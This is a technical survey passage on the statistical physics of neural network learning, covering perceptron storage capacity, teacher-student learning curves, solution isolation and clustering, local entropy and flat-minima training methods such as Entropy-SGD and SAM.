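Thomas Cover had established the capacity of 2 in 1965, long before the replica calculation. Each input defines a plane through the origin that separates the weights that give the output yes from those that give no. Together, n such planes cut the weight space into 2Σₖ C(n − 1, k) regions, where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and C is the binomial coefficient. Each region corresponds to one labelling that the perceptron can produce. Dividing the number of regions by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the exact probability that random labels have a solution. With 100 weights this is 93 per cent for 180 examples, 50 per cent for 200 and 9 per cent for 220, and the drop sharpens as N grows. For positive margins, *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) credits the proof of the capacity to Shcherbina and Tirozzi. Their proof relies on convexity, which binary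 weights lack.

For binary weights, even small improvements on the simple count were difficult. In the late 1990s Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, proved that the capacity is at least some fixed amount above 0 and below 1, without finding its value. Talagrand also verified the replica-symmetric formula for the entropy at small loads. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues studied the same formula for more general constraints in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*.

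Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that solutions exist below 0.833 with a probability that stays above zero, provided a certain function of one variable has its maximum at zero. To remove the common lean that inflates the average count, they first used an algorithm to estimate the centre of the solution set, then counted solutions relative to that centre. Later work on sharp thresholds raised the probability to near certainty.

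*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved the matching upper bound. This proof also depended on a condition, that a function of two variables is never positive. Plots suggested that both conditions held, but they did not prove it because a plot samples only some of the points. The best unconditional upper bound at the time was 0.847.

Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions by computer, which completed the proof. The capacity at zero margin lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, both for Gaussian inputs and for the +1 and −1 inputs that Krauth and Mézard had used. The programs use ball arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed error bound for every number, so one computation can prove an inequality over a whole patch of the plane. This method fails at the maximum of Huang's function, because the function is exactly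 zero there and any error bound includes positive numbers. Near the maximum, the proof instead shows that an upper bound on the function curves downwards along every line leading away from that point.

Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of this work in long unattended sessions. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics. Cross-checks revealed two errors, one in an integration rule and one in a sign. Ball arithmetic could not have revealed either, because it guarantees that a formula is calculated correctly but not that the formula itself is right.

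OpenAI released a more general result in September 2026, *The free energy of the Ising random perceptron*. Its formula gives the limit of log Z per weight as an optimisation over every possible level of grouping among the replicas. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts in the company's mathematics repository. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) reached the same formula by another route in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*. The version they compare covers soft constraints, where every weight setting contributes a positive amount to Z. In Gardner's count, a setting with any mistake contributes zero.

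The proof for binary weights is complete only at zero margin (κ = 0). Huang's upper bound extends to other margins if certain numerical conditions hold, but these conditions depend on the margin, and Shmalo verified them only for κ = 0.

### What random labels say about learning

A perfect fit below capacity is no evidence that a perceptron has learned anything, because it could have fitted random labels equally well. Far above capacity, random labels almost never have a solution, so a perfect fit is strong evidence of structure. For example, with 100 continuous weights and 400 examples, Cover's formula puts the probability that any weight setting fits random labels below one in 10²². The formula holds for any inputs, Gaussian or not, as long as every set of 100 is linearly independent.

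Every weight setting has a test error of about one half on new random labels, so random labels cannot show why one solution generalises better than another. The capacity for random labels also does not apply to labels that follow a rule, because if the perceptron can represent the rule, at least one solution exists at any load.

The entropy also falls more slowly when the labels come from another perceptron whose weights are drawn from the same prior. That perceptron is a typical member of the solution set, so if a fraction f of the solutions classifies a new input as positive, the correct label is positive with probability f. The correct label therefore eliminates the smaller group of solutions more often than the larger one. At an overlap of 0.5 between solutions, each example lowers the entropy by 0.5 nats on average, half as much as an example with a random label.

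## Learning curves from the competition of entropy and error

In the teacher-student model, a perceptron with fixed weights w*, called the teacher, labels the inputs. The labels therefore follow a rule, and theorists can calculate how well a student perceptron learns it from the inputs and labels alone. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one setting of its weights fits every example. The student's test error ε is the fraction of new inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher, and a learning curve shows how ε falls as the load α grows.

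### Sorting students by test error

A student with test error ε gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it fits all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). If exp(Ns(ε)) students have that error before any data arrive, the expected number that still fit afterwards is

exp(N[s(ε) + α log(1 − ε)]).

The entropy s(ε) is larger at high error, because most weight settings have little in common with the teacher. But the examples eliminate poor students faster, which shifts the survivors towards low error. When N is large, nearly all the expected survivors have the error that maximises the sum in the brackets. The densities of states in earlier sections sorted weight settings by training loss, whereas s(ε) sorts them by test error, since every survivor here has a training loss of zero.

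This is an annealed estimate, since it averages the number of survivors rather than its logarithm. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned the estimate into a theorem for finite classes of functions. As N grows, every student that fits the data almost certainly has an error no higher than the largest ε at which the sum in the brackets is zero, because the expected number of survivors above that ε approaches zero.

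### The jump for binary weights

For a perceptron whose inputs have no preferred direction, the error depends only on the angle between the two weight vectors. With overlap R = w·w*/N,

ε = arccos(R)/π.

A binary student with a fraction p of its weights wrong has R = 1 − 2p, so p = sin²(πε/2). The number of such students is about exp(NH(p)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), so s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)).

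With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, about exp(562) students have a quarter of their weights wrong, which gives them an error of 1/3. Each fits all the examples with probability exp(−405), so about exp(157) of them should do so. Only 1,000 students have exactly one wrong weight, which is enough to give them an error of 2 per cent. The expected number of these that fit all the examples is about 0.0000015.

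The surviving students therefore consist of the teacher and a large group of students with high error, with almost none in between. More examples shrink this group and slowly lower its error, but don't bring it close to the teacher. At α = 1.448 the group disappears while its error is still about 0.25. Only the teacher is left, so the error drops to zero in a first-order transition.

### The smooth curve for continuous weights

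If the weights can lie anywhere on a sphere, the volume of students at overlap R is proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2), apart from factors that don't matter for large N. The entropy is then s(ε) = log sin(πε), which goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero. The exact teacher has no volume, so it cannot take over the distribution as it does for binary weights. Setting the derivative of s(ε) + α log(1 − ε) to zero gives

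π(1 − ε) cot(πε) = α,

and for large α the solution approaches ε = 1/α.

| Examples per weight α | Annealed error, binary weights | Annealed error, continuous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

The replica method gives a curve of about 0.62/α for continuous weights, which has the same shape but a smaller constant. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) derives the same inverse dependence on the number of examples for any layered network whose training error is a smooth function of continuous weights. The λ/n law for singular models also has this form.

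### Annealed and replica thresholds

The value 1.448 is an upper bound on the true transition. As with random labels, rare datasets can dominate the annealed estimate. With 1,000 weights and α = 1.3, the expected number of wrong survivors is about exp(46), but a typical dataset leaves none. In 1990, Géza Györgyi used the replica method to average the logarithm instead and found an earlier transition. Haussler and colleagues give the replica value as 1.245 and report that exhaustive enumeration of networks with up to 32 weights agrees with it.

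Proofs brought the upper bound down towards this value. Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) showed that at α = 2.0821 the teacher is almost certainly the only binary perceptron that fits all the examples. Lyuu and Rivin's *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* then proved that the expected number of wrong perceptrons that fit all the examples vanishes above α = 1.44797 and grows exponentially with the number of weights at or below it, so counting them this way cannot lower the bound any further.

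Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula for a broad class of single-layer models and put the binary transition at about 1.249. Their proof applies when the student uses the true distribution of the teacher's weights and the true process that generates the labels. Gabrié and colleagues explain that replica symmetry is correct in this case because the teacher is statistically identical to a random draw from the posterior.

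The annealed estimate becomes exact in the limit of high temperature and many examples. If the energy counts wrong answers and β is small, a student's energy stays close to its expected value of αNε, and the quantity to maximise is s(ε) − αβε. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* uses this limit, which Seung and colleagues had worked out in 1992, to show the jump without replicas. For binary weights, the jump occurs at αβ = 1.70, where the error falls from 0.30 to zero. At β = 0.01, the jump requires 170 examples per weight.

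Past the transition, a training algorithm may still fail to find the teacher. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* reports that, for an intermediate number of examples, perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, a disordered state where a slow search can stay trapped. Barbier and colleagues compared optimal performance with that of approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight. For the binary perceptron, the data determine the teacher's weights above a load of about 1.25, but the algorithm finds them only above about 1.49. *The Copycat Perceptron* (2023) studies a possible remedy, in which several binary students train together and attract one another.

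### Comparison with worst-case bounds

Computer scientists more often bound the test error without assuming anything about the inputs or the rule. The standard theory, due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a class of functions by its VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains the true rule, any function that fits n examples has an error of at most about D/n, up to logarithmic factors. If it does not, the theory guarantees an error within about √(D/n) of the best the class can achieve. Haussler and colleagues note that these are essentially the best bounds that hold for every input distribution.

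For the binary perceptron, such bounds fall as N/n. A wrong student has an error of at least about 2/(π√N), so the bounds guarantee perfect generalisation only once n is of order N^(3/2). With 1,000 weights, the simplest such bound, which treats all 2^N students alike, needs about 34,000 examples. Sorting the students by error lowers this to about 1,450.

The saving can be much larger. Haussler and colleagues also consider rules that accept an example only if every input in a chosen set is "yes", where each available input is "yes" half the time. If the true rule accepts everything, each example rules out about half of the inputs that could still be part of the rule. With 1,000 inputs, about 10 examples are therefore enough, whereas the VC bound requires a number of order 1,000. If the true rule rejects everything, the error falls slowly, without a jump. A bound that doesn't depend on the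 true rule must be the same in both cases.

The two approaches are consistent, because a worst-case bound has to hold for input distributions much harder than the one a physicist assumes. The shape of s(ε) can also produce learning curves that no simple power law describes. An entropy curve with two peaks can give two sudden drops in error. A small third peak between them may have no effect, because the examples have eliminated the students at that peak by the time the larger peak disappears.

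This detail requires knowing the input distribution, which is needed to calculate s(ε). The theorem also covers only finite classes, and its bound on the error of the worst surviving student can be far above the typical error. At α = 1.2, the annealed estimate of the error is 0.30 for a typical binary student, while the bound for all surviving students is 0.43.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued for a return to these methods in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017). Experiments had just shown that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels, so a bound based only on what a network can fit could not explain why the same network generalises when trained on real labels. Martin and Mahoney proposed describing training by an effective load and an effective temperature. Noise in the data lowers the effective load, and stopping training early raises the effective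 temperature. A small change in either can take a network across a phase boundary and make its test error jump.

Their argument explains why the same architecture can behave so differently on different data, but only qualitatively. It gives no formula for how far a given amount of label noise lowers the effective load of a real network, so it cannot predict where the jump should occur.

### Wide networks with finite width

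Extending the calculation to several layers is harder because the computation can be divided among the hidden units in many ways. The easiest case is a network with far more units in each layer than training examples. Its posterior predictions are those of a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed matrix K₀ of similarities between inputs. In this case, the hidden layers do not adapt to the task.

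In 2021 Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved deep linear networks with the width and the number of examples in a fixed ratio. A network with one hidden layer of k units illustrates the calculation. Its output is the sum of aⱼhⱼ(x)/√k over the units, where the hidden signals hⱼ are linear in the input. All weights have standard Gaussian priors. For fixed output weights a, averaging over the hidden weights makes the outputs on the n training inputs Gaussian with covariance uK₀, where u is the average of aⱼ². The evidence therefore depends on the output weights only through u.

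The prior holds u near 1 with a strength proportional to k, and the data pull on it with a strength proportional to n. If the network fits the labels y exactly, the most probable u satisfies

1 − u = (n/k)(1 − r/u), where r = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/n.

The ratio r measures how large the labels are compared with the size expected under the infinitely wide network. If r is 4, then u is close to 1 when k is much larger than n, equals 2 when k = n, and approaches 4 when k is much smaller than n. The formula requires K₀ to have an inverse, so the number of examples cannot exceed the number of input dimensions.

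This learning is limited because the number u multiplies every similarity by the same factor. It cancels from the average prediction, so only the uncertainty around that prediction changes. In 2023 Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues found a similar rescaling in nonlinear networks by approximating certain sums over hidden units as Gaussian. Fully connected networks in this regime amount to kernel methods with well-chosen regularisation. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* cites a result by Aiudi and colleagues that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, can perform best at a finite width, unlike fully connected networks.

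### When hidden units specialise

Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied networks whose hidden perceptrons vote on the answer. The error levelled off above zero when the number of examples grew in proportion to the number of inputs, but dropped discontinuously when it grew in proportion to the number of weights. The drop occurred with both continuous and binary weights, so a jump in a multi-layer network doesn't require binary weights.

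The jump comes from specialisation. Hidden units are interchangeable, so with few examples each student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Above a threshold number of examples, each student unit aligns with a particular teacher unit. Schwarze and Hertz studied the limit of many hidden units, but far fewer than the number of inputs.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. The layer widths in their networks are proportional to the input dimension d, and the number of weights and the number of examples n are both proportional to d². The student has the same architecture as the teacher, uses the distribution of the teacher's weights as its prior, and learns by sampling the posterior. The central assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and several sampled students on a new input are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance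 then determines the test error.

To find the covariance, they expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a series whose first terms are linear, quadratic and cubic. For one hidden layer with equal output weights, the average squared test error, leaving out the noise in the labels, is

(μ₂²/2)(R_max − R₂) + Σ_{ℓ≥3} (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − Q^ℓ).

Here μ_ℓ are the coefficients of the series. R₂, whose maximum is R_max, measures how well the student reproduces the quadratic part of the teacher, and Q is the overlap between matching hidden units. The linear part contributes nothing, because d² examples are more than enough to learn its d unknowns.

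As long as Q is zero, the student can learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, and everything else acts as noise. For an odd activation function such as tanh, μ₂ is zero, so the predicted error stays level until the units specialise and then drops suddenly. The drop is sudden because the student has to align its weights substantially or not at all. An overlap of 0.2 removes less than 1 per cent of the error, because 0.2³ is 0.008. The entropy lost by aligning the weights grows as Q², which is larger than Q³ when Q is small, so the entropy lost in a slight alignment outweighs the reduction in error.

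Units with different output weights specialise at different times, starting with those that affect the output most. If the output weights take a continuous range of values, the theory predicts an infinite series of small transitions instead of one large one. In deeper networks, layers near the input specialise first, and deeper teachers require more data to learn. Huang and Deng caution that whether networks begin to learn features at a sharp transition depends on the model.

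### How well the theory matches simulation

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory on networks with about 200 inputs and half as many hidden units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that started near the teacher gave errors close to those predicted for the specialised solution. To save time, they measured the error of one sampled network and halved it, because the teacher behaves like another draw from the posterior and a sampled network therefore has on average twice the squared error of the averaged prediction. They also checked the Gaussian assumption directly on networks with 300 inputs, where a statistic of the joint outputs differed from its predicted value by an average of 1.5 per cent.

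In runs from random weights, by contrast, when the output weights took only a few values, the error quickly fell to the level predicted for the unspecialised solution and then stalled. The time to escape this level grew exponentially with d. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also needed exponentially long training to specialise, and a fast message-passing algorithm stayed at the unspecialised level. For Gaussian output weights, the tests did not settle whether specialisation is hard to reach.

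These experiments confirm the predicted error of each solution better than they confirm the transition point. A run that starts near the teacher can stay there even when the unspecialised solution is more probable, and a run that starts from random weights can stay unspecialised even when the specialised solution is more probable. Locating the transition requires comparing the calculated free energies of the two solutions.

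The formulas may also be inexact in some cases. If the activation is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, the model's symmetry rules out specialisation, but the numerical solution seems to predict it when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The free energy is off by at most about 1 per cent in this case, and Barbier and colleagues could not tell whether the error came from the theory or the numerical integration. For activations without a quadratic part, they conjecture that the one-layer theory is exact and give a partial proof.

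### Unknown architectures and real data

All of these learning curves assume that the student can represent the rule. Seung and colleagues found that when it cannot, the annealed and high-temperature approximations generally predict the wrong curve. In this case, raising the temperature can lower the test error, and the landscape can have many minima separated by high barriers.

A student that is too large causes less trouble, at least in one model. Robin Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (academic year 2024/2025), covers restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn a probability distribution over inputs rather than labels. When the student had more hidden units than it needed, only some of them became correlated with the teacher's hidden units.

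Most of the calculations also assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, which real inputs are not. Barbier and colleagues extended theirs to correlated inputs and found that it still predicted performance on images of handwritten digits, although a teacher network still supplied the labels. When people label photographs, there are no teacher weights from which to define an overlap, so s(ε) has to be measured before it can be used to predict a learning curve.

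## Isolated and clustered solutions: local entropy and flat minima

The entropy of a perceptron's solutions gives their number but not their arrangement in weight space. The arrangement affects how easily a search that changes a few weights at a time finds solutions, because the search can move easily among solutions that are close together but has to hit an isolated one almost exactly. When the weights are binary, nearly all solutions are isolated. Simple algorithms find solutions anyway, and physicists trying to explain this developed a new measure of flatness and new ways of training deep networks.

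### Why typical solutions are isolated

Suppose a binary perceptron with 10,000 weights fits 5,000 random examples. Flipping one weight turns the weight vector by about 0.02 radians, so the new setting gets each example wrong with probability 0.6 per cent. The probability that it still fits all 5,000 is about 10⁻¹⁴, and there are only 10,000 neighbours one flip away. Flipping more weights gives more neighbours but also more mistakes. By this estimate, the expected number of neighbouring solutions stays below one until about 20 weights, or 0.2 per cent, have changed, and this percentage is the same for larger perceptrons.

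The estimate treats the examples as a random draw from those that the first solution fits, which differs from picking a typical solution for a given dataset. It took decades to close this gap. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved isolation for the symmetric perceptron, under an assumption about the critical points of one function. In October 2026 Gong and Li proved it for the ordinary binary perceptron, at every load and margin. They showed that, with high probability, all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on the load and the margin.

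### Algorithms that succeed anyway

In 1998 Kim and Roche gave an algorithm that provably finds solutions at loads below 0.005. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, credit Li, Schramm and Zhou with raising the proven limit to 0.1. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list four algorithms without such proofs that reach loads between 0.69 and 0.75, not far below the capacity of 0.833, in time that grows almost in proportion to problem size.

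They then started a random walk from each solution that these algorithms found, flipping one weight at a time and moving only to other solutions. An isolated solution allows no such step, but these walks travelled distances proportional to N. The algorithms were therefore finding solutions that the usual entropy calculation does not cover, since it describes only typical solutions.

### Local entropy

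Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of their weights. The local entropy of w is

S(w, d) = (1/N) log 𝒩(w, d).

For an isolated solution, 𝒩 is zero at small d, so the local entropy is minus infinity. In a dense cluster, the local entropy is positive even at very small d.

The ordinary partition function counts every solution once, so a rare cluster makes no visible difference to it. Baldassi and colleagues instead weighted each solution by its surroundings, using the sum

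Σ 𝒩(w, d)^y over all solutions w.

Suppose there are exp(100) typical solutions, each with exp(5) others at distance d, and only exp(20) clustered solutions, each with exp(15) others at that distance. The typical solutions contribute exp(100 + 5y) and the clustered ones exp(20 + 15y), so the clustered ones dominate once y exceeds 8. In the replica calculation, y can increase only until the entropy of the selected solutions reaches zero. The calculation uses that value of y to describe the densest regions.

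At every load below capacity, the calculation gave solutions whose closest neighbours were almost all solutions too. Above a load of about 0.77, the calculation became inconsistent at some distances. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the large connected structure around the dense cores breaks up at this load, which would explain why the algorithms stop working at about the same point. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, so it supports the existence of the clusters but does not prove it.

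When a teacher supplied the labels, solutions in dense regions had a much lower test error than typical ones. Their predicted learning curve also closely matched the measured errors of one of the simple algorithms. Their error is probably lower because the Bayesian prediction is a majority vote among all solutions, and a solution in the middle of a dense region gives roughly the same answer as a majority of its many neighbours. However, the teacher is isolated, so a perfect rule need not lie in a dense region.

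*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the dense regions form around solutions with a large margin. With inputs of +1 and −1, flipping one weight changes w·x/√N by 2/√N, so a solution with margin κ remains a solution after any κ√N/2 flips. At a load of 0.5 the largest possible margin is about 0.418, which allows any 20 flips among 10,000 weights. The effects of most sets of flips partly cancel, so a solution can usually tolerate many more. Typical solutions with the same positive margin are isolated from each other, but each has exponentially many solutions with smaller margins around it.

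### What mathematicians have proved about the clusters

This explanation requires that well-connected clusters exist and that algorithms avoid isolated solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such clusters exist at low loads, for both the ordinary and the symmetric perceptron. They showed that a connected cluster stretches across almost the whole weight space, and that an efficient algorithm based on repeated majority votes finds solutions in it.

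Gong and colleagues proved the second for stable algorithms, whose output barely moves when the data change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. If it almost always finds a solution, it almost never finds an isolated one, so its solutions must be atypical, since typical solutions are isolated. The proof perturbs the dataset slightly and shows that the region around the old isolated solution cannot then reliably contain exactly one solution. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) addresses algorithms that fix the weights one at a time, without looking at the inputs belonging to later weights.

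### The overlap gap property

Clusters alone do not determine when the search is easy. Abbe and colleagues also found large clusters in the symmetric perceptron at loads far above those that any known efficient algorithm can handle. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, therefore looked for another obstacle, the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if two solutions can be very similar or quite different, but their overlap never falls within some interval in between. The gap applies to every solution, whereas isolation can apply to most solutions but not to a few.

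Stable algorithms fail to find solutions if the gap also holds between solutions for related datasets. Suppose no such pair has an overlap between 0.6 and 0.8. We run a stable algorithm on one dataset, then gradually replace the data until none of the original remains, rerunning the algorithm at each stage. The overlap between the latest output and the first starts at 1 and ends well below 0.6, since the last dataset is unrelated to the first. A stable algorithm changes its output only slightly at each stage, so at some stage the overlap must fall between 0.6 and 0.8, and at least one of those two outputs is not a solution. Using groups of m solutions instead of pairs gives stronger results, because a group whose overlaps all lie in a given interval is less likely to exist than a single such pair.

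For the symmetric perceptron, where w·x/√N must lie between −κ and κ, Gamarnik and colleagues proved such a gap when κ is small. At κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to a load of 0.14. The best known algorithm works up to a constant times κ², and the proven gap begins at a constant times κ² log₂(1/κ). Without the constants, these loads are 0.0001 and about 0.0007. Stable algorithms fail above the load where the gap begins, although solutions are still plentiful there.

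The theorem does not exclude other algorithms. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) gives the example of finding the shortest path through a network, which fast algorithms can do despite an overlap gap. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found the exact performance limit of algorithms whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in input, for a broad class of perceptron problems. Their theory describes the rare dense cluster precisely, as a tree of solutions that branches densely at every scale.

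### Solutions with a few mistakes

All these results require a perfect fit, which practical training often does not reach. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) extends the analysis to weight settings that get some training examples wrong. If the energy counts mistakes, typical settings remain isolated even when the temperature is raised, because the energy still jumps whenever an example crosses the decision boundary. If the energy is instead a penalty that grows smoothly from zero at the boundary, typical settings can stop being isolated at any positive temperature.

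They then used the replica method to estimate where the overlap gap begins for the ordinary binary perceptron. For perfect fits, the estimate is a load of 0.784 with random labels and 1.154 with labels from a teacher. These values are probably too high, because the estimated threshold starts to rise once the groups of solutions are large enough, and the true threshold cannot rise with group size. Allowing more mistakes moved the threshold to higher loads, and a message-passing algorithm on perceptrons with 8,000 weights followed the same trend.

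When a teacher provides the labels, stable algorithms cannot reach perfect solutions at loads between about 1.15 and 1.49. Perfect students other than the teacher exist only in isolated groups, and they disappear at a load of about 1.25. Dense regions with a small training error persist through the whole range. The algorithm reached these regions, which had a lower test error than typical settings at the same temperature. In this model, requiring a perfect fit makes the search harder and is not necessary for good predictions.

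### Hidden layers and continuous weights

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same mixture of isolated and dense solutions when each weight can take several values. Baldassi and colleagues extended this result to binary networks with one hidden layer in 2021. With continuous weights, a solution usually has other solutions arbitrarily close to it, so the contrast is between narrow and wide regions, and the local entropy becomes the logarithm of a volume.

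*Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) defines the local entropy of a network with weights w as (1/N) times the logarithm of the fraction of a ball around w in which the training error is no higher than at w. The paper compares it with the "local energy", the average rise in training error when random noise changes each weight in proportion to its size. Unlike the local entropy, the local energy is easy to estimate in a large network.

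Local entropy and local energy could both be computed for a small network with nine hidden units, which learned to tell dresses from coats in 500 small images. Across 50 runs per method, the ranking of the training methods by local entropy agreed with their rankings by local energy and by test error. This supports using local energy in larger networks, where the agreement is assumed.

### From interacting copies to training algorithms

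Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, turned local entropy into a search method without computing it. If y is a whole number, the yth power of a sum over neighbours is a sum over all choices of y neighbours. Sampling from the reweighted distribution is therefore the same as sampling y copies of the network that attract each other. At a load of 0.3 with three copies, the time to find a solution by slow cooling grew roughly as N^1.7, whereas it grew exponentially without the attraction. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with attraction and three billion without.

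For ordinary deep networks, the quantity to minimise is the local entropy loss,

L_LE(w) = −(1/β) log ∫ exp(−βL(w′) − (βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′.

The second term keeps w′ near w, and a larger γ restricts the integral to a smaller neighbourhood. The gradient is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ over the Gibbs distribution in the integral, so descending it moves w towards the average of its good neighbours. Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced, does this in a double loop:

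1. Start an explorer w′ at the current weights w.
2. Move the explorer a few steps down the loss on small batches, with a pull back towards w and a little added noise.
3. Keep a running average of the explorer's positions, with more weight on later ones.
4. Move w towards that average and start again.

Replicated SGD uses several copies in place of the explorer:

1. Train each copy with ordinary SGD on its own batches.
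2. Every few steps, compute the average of the copies' weights and pull each copy towards it.
3. Strengthen the pull gradually until the copies collapse onto one another, and use their average as the trained network.

A weak pull at first lets the copies explore a large region, and a strong pull later brings them down to a minimum inside it. Pittorino and colleagues increased the pull by a factor of 10,000 over training and compared both methods with SGD on image classifiers. The table shows some of their test errors in per cent. The methods in the middle columns made the same number of passes over the data as SGD, and in the last column each of three copies made that many passes.

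| Images | Network | SGD | Replicated SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD, 3 × data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 2.1 | 2.2 | not tested | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 45.2 | 41.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |

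With equal compute, the gains are clear on Tiny ImageNet and small or absent for the strongest CIFAR networks. The last column has no matching SGD run with three times the training. In the networks examined, the new methods also reached minima with lower local energy. Still, the results are stronger evidence about the algorithms than about the entropy formula, because Entropy-SGD took only five inner steps with almost no added noise, which samples a Gibbs distribution only very roughly. Without noise, it approximates a procedure that looks for the best nearby point instead of the widest region.

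Researchers who want flat minima now more often use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. SAM takes a step of fixed length up the slope of the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximately minimises the highest loss within a small radius. Local entropy measures the volume of nearby weights with low loss, so a few directions in which the loss rises steeply affect it less. SAM needs two gradients per update, compared with five for Entropy-SGD in these experiments, and has no inner loop to tune. Pittorino and colleagues compared their methods only with SGD, so we cannot tell from their figures which approach gives the lower test error.

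### The rescaling objection

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness, as researchers usually measured it, cannot determine how well a network generalises. For example, the two-weight chain, whose output is abx, computes the same function at every point on the curve ab = 1. But the curvature across the curve is proportional to a² + b², so it is 50 times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), and 5,000 times larger at (100, 0.01). Rescaling a ReLU network in the same way can make it as sharp as we like without changing its test error.

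The same objection applies to local entropy in a ball of fixed radius. Near the curve, the settings with a loss below some small tolerance form a strip whose width is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²). A small disc around (10, 0.1) therefore contains about one-seventh as much low-loss area as a disc of the same size around (1, 1). Measuring the strip's total area instead does not help, because the strip extends forever and its area is infinite.

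Under a prior, the total volume of weight settings that compute a given function, to within a tolerance, is finite. The objection doesn't apply to this total because it is the same whichever of those settings training finds, although it does depend on the prior. The objection still applies to the prior-weighted volume near a single setting. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density at (10, 0.1) is exp(49) times smaller than at (1, 1), which makes the difference between the two settings even larger. The local learning coefficient is the same at both, but it measures only how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, not its size.

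The local energy of Pittorino and colleagues avoids the rescaling problem in another way, because its noise is proportional to each weight. With 10 per cent noise, the mean squared change in the product ab is 0.0201 everywhere on the curve. Adding noise of a fixed size 0.1 to each weight gives 0.0201 at (1, 1) but 1.0002 at (10, 0.1). A variant of SAM scales its radius with the weights for the same reason. Proportional noise does not make the local energy invariant under every symmetry, though. In a linear network, any invertible mixing of the hidden units leaves the function unchanged if the next layer undoes it, but it can change the local energy. Binary weights cannot be rescaled, so the objection does not affect the perceptron results.

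### Whether flatness predicts generalisation

The objection shows that flatness can't predict test error for every weight setting, but it could still do so among the networks that training reaches. Gradient descent from an ordinary start rarely ends at a setting as lopsided as (100, 0.01). Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2019 by evaluating more than 40 candidate measures on thousands of convolutional networks. Local energy was among the best and most consistent predictors, as Pittorino and colleagues report.

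Later tests have been less favourable to flatness. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect, on networks including transformers and fine-tuned models. Sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalisation in some cases and harmed it in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. Jiang's networks were all small image classifiers, so flatness may predict generalisation within one family of networks and fail across others.

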